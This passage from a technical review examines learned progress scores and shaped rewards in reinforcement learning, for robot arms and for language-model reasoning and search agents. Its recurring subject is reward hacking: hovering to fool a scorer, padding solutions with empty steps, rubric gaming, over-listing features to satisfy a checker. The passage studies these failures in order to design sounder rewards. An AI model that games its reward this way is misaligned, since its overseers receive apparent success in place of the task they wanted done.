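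Zhai and colleagues gave VLAC one example of each task and tested it on successful and failed robot videos. Its order score, which combines forward and reversed playback, was 0.89 on the successes and 0.44 on the failures, and they took this as strong evidence that VLAC identifies mistakes. The gap shows that VLAC responds differently to failed attempts. But random fluctuations in VLAC's score during a failure would also lower the order score, so the result doesn't establish that VLAC's score falls when the mistake happens.

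Comparisons with human judges show a similar weakness. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three models trained mainly on successes or general data. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72 to 77 percent of the time on pick-and-place tasks and 52 to 62 percent of the time on tool use. Chance agreement is 50 percent. In one video, two of the models' scores kept rising while nuts spilled beside the plate. The researchers summed each model's outputs over a whole attempt, so the percentages don't directly measure how well a score-change reward would rank the same attempts.

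### Staying accurate where the agent goes

A score must also be accurate in the states that the trained agent will reach. Demonstrations cover a narrow range of behaviour, and an agent that maximises the score will leave that range if it finds higher scores elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues saw signs of this in a simulated kitchen, where a planner tried many sequences of actions and favoured those with the highest reward. As the planner tried more sequences per step, its success rate with VIP rose from about 30 to 44 percent. When the reward came from other image networks, more search often made the results worse. Ma and colleagues infer that those networks gave high scores to states unrelated to progress, and that a stronger search was more likely to find such states.

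Broader training data seems to help. On four tasks with a real robot arm, policies that used VIP trained on the large collection of human videos succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of attempts. When VIP was trained only on the roughly 20 demonstrations of each task, the policies never succeeded, and a safety system stopped almost all their movements. But the reward may not have caused these failures, because policies that used the same narrowly trained network to process images and imitated the demonstrations without any reward also failed.

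Tian and colleagues argue for collecting more data on bad behaviour, which researchers often filter out of robot datasets. They found that showing a general-purpose model videos of real failures, rather than only written descriptions, improved its agreement with people. Such videos will help most if they resemble the mistakes the new agent makes.

The agent may also reach states that the camera doesn't show, for example because its own arm blocks the view. In Liang and colleagues' tests, most models that compared two images still reported progress when no view showed the task, and none could report that the images showed too little to judge.

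A benchmark of fixed videos cannot fully test this requirement, because the videos don't change in response to the score. Training an agent on the score does test it, but a better policy doesn't prove that the score is accurate. Zhang and colleagues caution that the outcome also depends on how the agent explores, how its policy works and how researchers reset the task.

### Adding up to zero around a loop

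Finally, the changes must be path-consistent, meaning that they sum to zero around any loop. Suppose a model outputs +0.3 for going from state A to state B and −0.1 for going back. Each round trip earns a reward of 0.2, so a hundred round trips earn 20, although the agent ends where it started. This is the same incentive as in the bicycle example, except that this model does penalise moving away, but not enough to cancel the reward for returning.

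With a single state score this can't happen, because its changes telescope to zero around any loop, however wrong the scores are.

Conversely, any path-consistent reward must come from a state score. Chen and colleagues prove this for a reward F(x, y) paid when progress moves from x to y. Define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from 0 to x. Since the loop from 0 to y and back sums to zero, F(y, 0) = −h(y). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 then gives

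h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0,

so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). Ji and colleagues prove a matching result for states in general and conclude that models which compare pairs of images usually lack this property.

TimeRewarder trains on equal and opposite labels, but this does not guarantee that every loop has zero total reward. The outputs may not match the labels exactly, and even perfectly opposite outputs only guarantee this for loops between two states. A model could output +0.3 from A to B, +0.3 from B to C and +0.4 from A to C, with the signs reversed for the return trips. The loop from A to B to C and back to A would then give a total reward of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. The total for going from A to C would also depend on whether the camera recorded B.

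VLAC's rule for adding up changes keeps the total below 1 in this kind of case, but it doesn't remove the problem. A forward change of +0.3 needs a change of about −0.43 on the way back to cancel it. If the model outputs −0.1 instead, an agent that starts at 0.5 and shuttles between A and B reaches 0.96 after ten round trips, as if the task were almost finished.

Zhai and colleagues' results contain some evidence that VLAC's predictions are inconsistent in practice. They measured the order correlation with videos played forward and in reverse, which should give similar values. On robot videos from a dataset VLAC had trained on, both were 1.00 when the model had an example to refer to. On videos of human hands, with no example, the correlation was 0.05 forward and 0.48 in reverse. These figures don't measure how much reward an agent could get from a loop.

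A state score gives less protection against reward hacking if it depends on the video so far as well as the current state. If such a score drifts upward with time, a robot can leave a position, return to it, and earn a reward for the detour because the score there is now higher. This gain is limited because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 1 in total, whereas the sum of inconsistent changes can grow without limit.

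The proof also suggests a way to repair a model that predicts changes. A program can use the model to compare every image with the same fixed reference image, rather than with the previous image, and use the result as the state's score. The differences between these scores are path-consistent by construction. However, the model must then compare images that may be far apart, and a small step's reward becomes the difference between two large and possibly inaccurate estimates.

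## How an agent profits from errors in the score

A score whose changes sum to zero around every loop can still have its lowest value at the wrong state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which its learned reward model wrongly rewarded.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot arm starts with a score of L = 1.0. When it holds the ball, L = 0.1, because the scorer is slightly off even then. When it hovers in front of the ball and only looks as if it is holding it, L = 0. An attempt ends when the arm comes to rest, and there is no discounting. If there is a task reward, it is 1 for grasping the ball and 0 otherwise.

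| Reward | Return for grasping | Return for hovering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score changes alone | 0.9 | 1.0 | Hovering |
| Task reward plus β times the score changes, end scores left in | 1 + 0.9β | β | Hovering if β > 10 |
| Task reward plus β times the score changes, end potentials set to zero | 1 + β | β | Grasping |

If the agent is rewarded only for score changes, its best strategy is to hover. Adding a task reward helps if the weight β on the score changes is small enough, but hovering still wins when β exceeds 10. This threshold depends on the scorer's scale. If the same scorer gave its output in percent, as 100, 10 and 0, hovering would win when β exceeded 0.1.

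In the last row, the potential rises from −1.0 at the start to 0 at the end wherever the arm comes to rest, which satisfies the end-state condition of the invariance theorem. The agent therefore receives the same β for either choice, and grasping still earns more, by exactly the task reward.

### Definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the reward the designer wants, and J₂(π) its expected return under the reward the agent receives. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π' with

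J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

Switching from π' to π then raises the measured return but lowers the true return. Switching from grasping to hovering has this effect when the agent receives only score changes.

Very few rewards pass this test. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must either always or never clean a given room, but not if it can clean a room some of the time. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time does work worth 1.5 but earns 0.5, while one that cleans only the attic does work worth 1 and earns 1.

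Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can involve chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds when considering only nearly optimal policies.

Potential-based shaping with end potentials set to zero keeps the task reward's ranking of policies, so an agent can't earn a higher shaped return with a policy that does worse on the task. Rewarding only score changes would generally give the same protection only if the learned score were a straight-line function of the true one, which is too much to expect of a trained model.

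The definition's strictness limits its practical use, because it counts any misranked pair, including pairs the agent will never come across. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from a hackable pair whether the policy the agent ends up with is good, bad or catastrophic.

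Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. The measured reward must correlate with the true reward under that policy, which excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the measured reward gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one.

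Suppose an arm trained by imitation grasps the ball in 60 percent of attempts, hovers in 0.1 percent and otherwise never leaves its starting position. Across these attempts, the total score change and the task reward have a correlation of 0.997. But the policy with the highest total score change always hovers, so an arm that follows it succeeds in 0 percent of attempts instead of 60 and is hacking its reward under this definition too.

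### Hacking or slow learning

An arm that hovers may be hacking its reward, or it may not have learned better yet. Comparing its measured return with the return it would get for grasping shows which. With score changes alone, switching to grasping lowers the return from 1.0 to 0.9, so more training will not fix the problem. With a task reward and end potentials at zero, switching raises the return from β to 1 + β. An arm that still hovers has not learned this yet, like the agents that kept stepping into lava under the straight-line potential. Forbes and colleagues limit the guarantee for their own shaping method to agents that have converged to an optimal policy, which cannot hack the added reward. An agent still in training may pursue that reward for a long time.

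A high return with few successes is therefore only a warning sign. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* flags training runs with a mean shaped reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20 percent, but describes this rule as a heuristic, not proof of hacking. With β = 1 and end potentials at zero, the rule would flag an arm that always hovers, because it earns 1 and never succeeds, even though grasping would earn it 2.

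Accuracy also doesn't determine how quickly an agent learns from a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are two reward models with those accuracies that train an agent at very different speeds. The slower one gives the initial policy's outputs nearly equal rewards, which leaves the agent little to learn from.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues produced both problems in one experiment (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026). They trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program considers ten features of a request, so the researchers could calculate exactly which ones caused each decision. They trained copies of the model on various faulty checkers and tracked the exact score of every answer without using it in training.

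One faulty checker gave credit if the features the model named were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for naming extra ones. The model hacked this reward by listing about eight features where three would do. Its measured reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another checker looked only at whether the model had stated the right decision. Nearly every answer passed, and since the training method learns from differences between answers, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. Its true score ended at 0.714, close to where it began. Models trained on the exact score did better than both, averaging 0.871, but only the first faulty checker rewarded the model for getting worse.

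Errors that left the ranking of answers mostly intact did little harm. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two answers, and whether it scored answers too high or too low on average. These measurements and a short trial run predicted which kind of problem would follow. The amount of damage varied a lot when they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, so this method is better at identifying a dangerous checker than at estimating how much damage it will do. All of these experiments rewarded the score of a whole answer rather than the change in score.

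### Two bounds on the loss

When score changes are the whole reward and γ = 1, the largest error at an end state limits how badly the agent can do. Let L* be the true score, and suppose that L differs from L* by at most ε at every end state the agent can reach. Let ŝ be the end state with the lowest learned score, which is where the agent goes, and s* the one with the lowest true score. Then

L*(ŝ) ≤ L(ŝ) + ε ≤ L(s*) + ε ≤ L*(s*) + 2ε.

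The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because ŝ has the lowest learned score. The agent therefore ends within 2ε of the best true score. The same argument works for expected scores when outcomes are uncertain. If training stops at a return δ below the maximum, the agent ends within 2ε + δ of the best true score.

If the true score in the example is 0 for grasping and 0.8 for hovering, and the learned scores are 0.1 and 0, then ε is 0.8 and the bound allows a loss of up to 1.6. The actual loss is 0.8. To guarantee that the agent grasps the ball, ε would have to be below 0.4.

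Errors at states along the way don't matter here, because those scores cancel, unless the discount doesn't match the reward formula. An equal error at every state is also harmless, since adding 5 to every score changes no reward. But if the arm can stop or run out of time anywhere, every reachable state is a possible end state, and the scorer has to be accurate at all of them.

The second bound applies when the designer adds the score changes to a task reward and leaves the end scores in. A policy's total return is then

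J(π) = J_task(π) + β[L(s₀) − E L(s_T)],

where E L(s_T) is the expected score at the end. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest total return and π* the one with the highest task return. Since J(π̂) is at least J(π*), and the starting score is the same for both,

J_task(π*) − J_task(π̂) ≤ β[E L(s_T) under π* − E L(s_T) under π̂] ≤ β(L_max − L_min).

The agent loses at most β(L_max − L_min) in task return, where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest scores among the reachable end states.

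That range is 0.1 between grasping and hovering, so the loss is at most 0.1β. Hovering loses 1, so the agent can choose it only if β is at least 10, which matches the table. Counting the starting position as a possible end state loosens the bound. The range is then 1.0, so the bound rules out hovering only for β below 1, although the real threshold is still 10.

This second bound does not depend on the scorer's accuracy, so random scores within the same range would be just as safe, though useless as guidance. A small β keeps the possible loss low, but it also weakens the guidance while the agent is learning. Setting the end potentials to zero makes the loss at the optimum zero for any β.

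### Why a small average error is not enough

The first bound depends on the largest error at any state where the agent can end up. Training a scorer reduces the average error on a set of data, and the largest error can be much bigger than that average. If hovering makes up a share p of the data and the average error is δ, the error for hovering can be as large as δ/p. With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.001, that limit is 10, which does not restrict a score between 0 and 1. If the data contain no hovering, the average error gives no information about the error for hovering.

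Training then makes the rare state the usual one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that optimisation can concentrate on outputs whose scores are far too high. A scorer that is accurate on average can thus lead to high regret, which is the gap between the best possible true return and the agent's. The agent does not need to understand the scorer's errors for this to happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that repeatedly keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough.

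Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much this shift matters:

true gain ≥ (1/r)[measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviations. The correlation under the base policy is r, and χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits certain states and actions than the base policy.

We can apply the formula to the imitation-trained arm by treating each attempt as a single choice. The arm hovered once in 1,000 attempts, so χ² is 999 for an arm that always hovers. The measured gain is 1.04 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 2.26 even with a correlation of 0.997. The formula therefore allows a true loss of up to 1.23 standard deviations, and the actual loss, from 60 percent success to zero, is 1.22.

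Laidlaw and colleagues tested five simulated tasks in which the measured and true rewards correlated under a base policy. Without restraint, the trained agents earned less true reward than the base policy on all five. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars received a reward for average speed as a stand-in for short journeys. They learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other cars waiting indefinitely. Penalising a high χ² brought the true reward above the base policy's on every task. These results use the best penalty strength for each task, which would be harder to identify without access to the true reward. The rewards were levels, collected at every step in four of the tasks and once per response in the language-model task.

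*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct evidence that a reward model's high accuracy does not ensure good behaviour. The researchers trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons between attempts by simulated robots, then trained some agents on the learned reward and others on the true reward.

| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
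|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the badly behaved agents had a higher learned return than the agents trained on the true reward, so slow learning cannot explain the result.

The feeding robot had a false target much like the hovering arm's. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two are equal until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

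Tien and colleagues' agents received the current value of the learned reward at every step. Rewarding changes in the score instead would not have helped with the feeding robot, because a score based on signed distance is still lowest behind the head. It might have helped with the reaching robot, which folded its arm and spun very fast, and kept collecting reward for its speed. With undiscounted score changes, the robot would have been rewarded only once for speeding up, but it would still have earned the most reward by ending the attempt spinning.

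### Paying only for gains

Designers sometimes reward improvements and ignore setbacks, using the reward max(0, L(s) − L(s')). The agent can then profit from loops, which rewarding the full change in score prevents. If the arm can move back and forth between a pose with L = 0.6 and one with L = 0.4, each cycle earns 0.2, because the return trip gives a reward of 0 instead of −0.2. Five cycles earn 1.0, more than the 0.9 for grasping the ball. In an attempt of 500 steps, with two steps per cycle, the total is 50. Even with γ = 0.99, cycling forever is worth about 10, so adding a task reward of 1 would not make grasping the ball promptly the best policy.

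The fault is in the reward formula, as it was for the bicycle that rode in circles. The scores for both poses may be exactly right.

A learned scorer makes this worse, because its output usually fluctuates a little from image to image. Suppose the arm stands still and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. Half of the changes are then increases, and the average reward per step is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With σ = 0.01, an arm that does nothing for 500 steps collects about 2.8, three times the reward for grasping. If decreases are penalized as well, the changes cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last scores.

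Rewarding the agent only when the score beats its previous best in the attempt is safer, because the total reward can't exceed the difference between the starting score and the lowest one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* similarly notes that an agent can't collect one-time milestone bonuses repeatedly, but that these bonuses can still change which path is best. In the example, the arm would receive 0.9 for going straight to the ball and 1.0 for hovering in front of it first. If this were the whole reward, the arm would have no reason to grasp the ball afterwards.

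### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers have measured how agents exploit learned rewards most carefully in language models, where a reward model usually scores each finished response once. This rewards the score itself rather than its change, but undiscounted score changes used alone rank finished responses the same way, so an agent gains from exploiting the same errors. The measurements apply less well to discounted score changes, and not at all to the optimal policy for a task reward with correctly applied potential-based shaping.

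In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of human judgements. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised responses against a small model's score and checked the result with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

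They tried two ways of optimising. One was to sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score, and the other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

d(a − bd) for the best of n responses, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

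where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

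Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If a designer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by only about √(2 log N) standard deviations. Under this law, 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by about 40 percent, and letting K grow much beyond log M risks over-optimisation without raising that maximum.

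Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best true gain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the formula may not hold for reinforcement learning.

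In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist to produce the reward. Three stronger models graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward kept rising while the stronger graders' scores levelled off.

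Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the checklist items for which an answer had gained credit since the previous evaluation. During training, the share of these that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. Larger policies showed the same pattern in medicine, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size.

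When judges compared whole answers without the checklist, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the better grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklists mostly rewarded completeness. In the first bound, ε has to include the gap between the labels and what the designer wants, and matching the labels more accurately does not reduce that gap.

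Another possible remedy is to keep retraining the scorer on the agent's latest outputs, as the painting systems did with their discriminators. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

Whether an agent finds an error depends partly on what it already knows. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which only two of eight language models learned to hack their reward. The true reward of those two merely stopped improving. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

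## Score changes as step rewards for language models

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes out its reasoning in steps, but a checker can usually judge only the final answer. A process reward model scores each step. Researchers first used these scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, which worked well. Training a model on the scores was harder. Early attempts added up the scores, which rewards the level of the score at every step, as the closeness bonus on the grid did.

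### Summed step scores and the Delta rule

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, and a process reward model added a score of up to 1 for each step. To label the process reward model's training data, the researchers had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times and counted a step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

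Before this training, the model solved 24.90 percent of the test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.58 percent. Training on both the success reward and the step scores instead lowered it to 11.16 percent after one pass through the training data, and accuracy kept falling with further training.

The model had learned to write more steps. One answer to a question about the tenth term of a sequence began with steps like "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and continued with steps like "Step nothing", which scored 0.13, for a return of 146.42. About forty such empty steps earn as much reward as a correct answer, and only the length limit stops the model from writing more.

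Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The Clip rule subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. A good step then earns nothing and a bad step loses something, so padding can't pay. The Delta rule gives step k the reward

score(k) − score(k+1).

The last step gets no step reward, and the step before it gets its full score. Here is an example with four steps:

| Step | Score | Delta reward | Delta rewards from this step on |
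|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 (last) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The training algorithm credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, and under Delta these telescope to the step's own score, as the last column shows. Good steps therefore get more credit even though Delta rewards drops in the score, where a progress reward would reward rises. Step 2 gets the largest reward because the step after it is poor. The total for the whole solution is the first score, 0.9. If the model inserts fifty empty steps after step 3, summing the scores would add another 6.5 to its reward, more than it gets for a correct answer. Under Delta the total is still 0.9, and none of the earlier steps gains any credit.

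Under Delta, a step's credit is the task reward plus the step's own score, including any error in that score. Under potential-based shaping, the credit is the task reward minus the potential of the state before the step, which the step cannot influence. Delta is therefore not potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. A wrong score can still favour a bad step under Delta, but by at most 1, and this limit no longer depends on the number of later steps.

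The model solved 30.68 percent of the problems with Delta and 31.44 percent with Clip and Delta together. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so these results are five and 43 more problems solved than with the success reward. On five other models, the combination changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.68 points compared with the success reward. The experiments are strong evidence that bounding the step rewards prevents the collapse, but much weaker evidence that the model learns anything from the bounded step scores that it would not learn from the final answer.

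### The minimum in place of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute reward hacking to summing the step scores. In their experiments, models trained on summed scores learned to write only the opening steps, which plan an approach and score well, and never to solve the problem. The paper instead credits every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score, and gives later steps 0. In the example above, steps 1 to 3 would each get 0.3 and step 4 would get 0. Adding fifty empty steps that each score 0.13 would lower the credit of the first three steps to 0.13, so the model would be penalized for padding.

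The change needs little code. Before adding up the scores, a program multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T). When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest-scoring step.

The two remedies treat the early steps of a failed solution differently. Delta credits step 1 with 0.9 whatever happens later, while the minimum lowers step 1's credit because of the mistake in step 3. An outcome reward is like the minimum in this respect, since a wrong answer lowers the credit of every step that led to it.

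With the minimum, Cheng and colleagues matched the results of training on verified answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. With the sum, training collapsed almost at once. Their best model also received verified rewards for a tenth of its training and averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. But some of their models shortened their answers to one step or none. Adding a step can never raise a minimum, so the rule by itself doesn't reward a model for writing more than one. Training also collapsed, within five updates, when the checker used for verified rewards accepted long, repetitive answers as correct.

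A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025), concludes that process reward models often help select among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and they can lead to severe reward hacking. Another, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026), warns that every added shaping reward gives the model something new to exploit. It also reports that nearly all training systems for language models set γ = 1, so most of the trouble with discounting doesn't arise here.

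In a more recent method, *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second language model finds the first mistake in a failed solution instead of scoring each step, and training penalises only what comes from that point on. Han and colleagues argue that this resists hacking, because a later mistake is always better than an earlier one and a fully correct solution remains best. Because a model could still postpone its mistake by padding, they give the correct part of a failed solution no bonus and treat any solution over the length limit as wrong from the start.

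### Rewarding a rise in belief: ΔBelief-RL

Process reward models need a label for every step. When the designers know the right answer, they can avoid step labels by using the probability that a language model assigns to that answer given the transcript so far. This score suits agents that gather information over several turns, because a useful turn should make the right answer easier to predict.

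Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents this way on 20 Questions. The agent has 20 turns to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, which another language model answers. After each answer, a program computes b_t, the probability that the agent's own network assigns to the secret word. The reward for turn t is

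outcome + λ max(log b_t − log b_(t−1), 0) + penalties.

If a question raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-probability rises by 2.30, and with λ = 0.1 the agent receives a reward of 0.23. If the probability falls, the reward is 0. The penalties apply to badly formatted questions, repeated questions and long games.

The researchers first tested whether the change in belief was a useful signal. At every turn, a model that had not yet trained on the belief reward wrote eight candidate questions. A program obtained an answer to each and kept the question that raised the belief most. Agents won more games this way at all three model sizes tested. The method can't be used in real play because it needs the secret word, but it shows that larger rises in belief tend to come from better questions.

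For training, Auzina and colleagues adapted GRPO, an algorithm that runs several attempts at the same task and credits each with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO usually gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. They instead compared each turn with the same turn in other games for the same word, so turn 3 of one game was compared with turn 3 of the others.

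The agent with 4 billion parameters won 33.72 percent of test games, compared with 24.36 percent for StarPO, which trains on whole games with GRPO. The agent with 1.7 billion parameters won 24.80 percent, compared with 16.54 percent for StarPO. The new method differs from StarPO in both the belief reward and the turn-by-turn comparison, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

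The agents also did better on tasks they weren't trained on. In a murder mystery game, the larger agent's first-try success rate was 28.5 points higher than StarPO's. These scores don't depend on the agent's belief, so merely learning to inflate that belief would not have raised them.

### Clipping, weights and loops

The rise in log-probability has no upper limit, so its scale matters. Auzina and colleagues compared five ways of handling it:

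| Treatment of the change | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | Worse; large negative values could swamp the outcome reward |
| Change relative to a slowly updated copy of the agent | Worse, for the same reason |
| Squashing with tanh | Worse; large and small changes became too similar |
| Falls set to zero | Best and most stable |
| Falls set to zero, then rescaled to a fixed range | Slightly worse than without rescaling |

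Setting falls in the score to zero thus made training work, even though the rewards no longer telescope. The weight λ mattered just as much. A weight of 0.1 gave the best results and 0.05 was stable, but training collapsed at 0.5 and above. If the agent's belief rises from one in a million to one half over a game, the log-probability rises by 13.1, which gives a reward of 1.3 with a weight of 0.1 and 6.6 with a weight of 0.5.

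They explain the choice of λ as balancing the two rewards and do not call the collapse reward hacking. It could be hacking, or the updates could have become too large and noisy to learn from. If it were hacking, the belief reward would keep rising while the agent won fewer games. If the belief reward and the win rate fell together, unstable updates would be the more likely cause.

In theory, clipping lets a model accumulate reward by repeatedly lowering and restoring the score, as does any reward that counts only increases. Suppose one question lowers the belief from 0.1 to 0.01 and the next restores it. The pair yields a reward of 0.23, and a game has room for ten such pairs, for a total of 2.3.

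However, the agent would find that hard to do in this game. It doesn't control the answers, and earlier answers stay in the transcript, so it can't easily lower its belief after raising it. The turn limit caps the number of loops, and the penalties reduce the reward for repetition and long games. The turn-by-turn comparison also discourages the drop in belief that every loop needs, because a question that lowers the belief earns 0, which is below average if questions at the same turn in other games raised it.

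The results are consistent with this. During training, the share of repeated questions and the number of questions per game both fell faster than under StarPO, which also penalised extra turns. This is good evidence that the agent was not looping by repeating questions. It is weaker evidence that the agent was not exploiting small random fluctuations in the belief, because a clipped reward also credits these and an agent could collect that reward without repeating a question.

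### TRACE

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents. Each answer depends on at least two documents. The agent can search, open a page or find text on it, and in training it has up to 60 such turns. The scorer is a copy of the model from before training, and its weights never change.

After each turn, the frozen model computes the average log-probability per word fragment of the correct answer, ℓ. This number is at most 0, and it is closer to 0 when the transcript makes the answer easier to predict. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + ε, where the small constant ε, 0.1 in training, keeps the logarithms below finite. The value of the transcript after k turns is

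V_k = log(d₀/d_k),

and the basic credit for a turn is the change in this value, log(d_k/d_(k+1)). A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, wherever it occurs. Here is a short search with invented numbers:

| Turn | ℓ after the turn | Gap d | Rise in ℓ | Log-ratio credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.9 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Search | −1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| The same search again | −1.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
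| Open the right page | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.39 |

The credits telescope to log(4.0/0.5) = 2.08, and the repeated search adds nothing. The last turn raises ℓ by less than the first but earns twice as much credit, because it closes three quarters of the remaining gap rather than half. In an example Tao and colleagues give from real transcripts, two turns each raised ℓ by about 3.55. The turn that started from −5.12 earned 1.18, while the one that started from −10.66 earned only 0.41 because it left the agent still far from predicting the answer.

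The turns that stand out by credit are often the ones a person would pick. In one attempt, the agent had to name the venue of a boxing match. Opening a match report that named the venue earned 5.86, and looking for the same fact again earned 0.00. In a failed attempt, the agent searched a page for a name and found it, but in a sentence about the wrong wedding. That turn earned −3.63.

A search may only produce a list of links, and the answer becomes easier to predict when the agent later opens one. TRACE therefore replaces the basic credit for each turn with a weighted average of the changes over that turn and the next two. Turns near the end also get a share of the final outcome. TRACE adds this credit, with a weight of 0.2, to each turn's usual GRPO credit for whether the final answer was right.

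These are the results for agents that began from the same models and trained on the same questions:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, outcome only | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average of four | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of four | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

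BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed document collection, and the other three benchmarks use the live web. TRACE beat GRPO on all four at both model sizes. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller, because GSPO, another outcome-only algorithm, scored 39.7 with the larger model on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the outcome reward, and the turn credit added five or six points.

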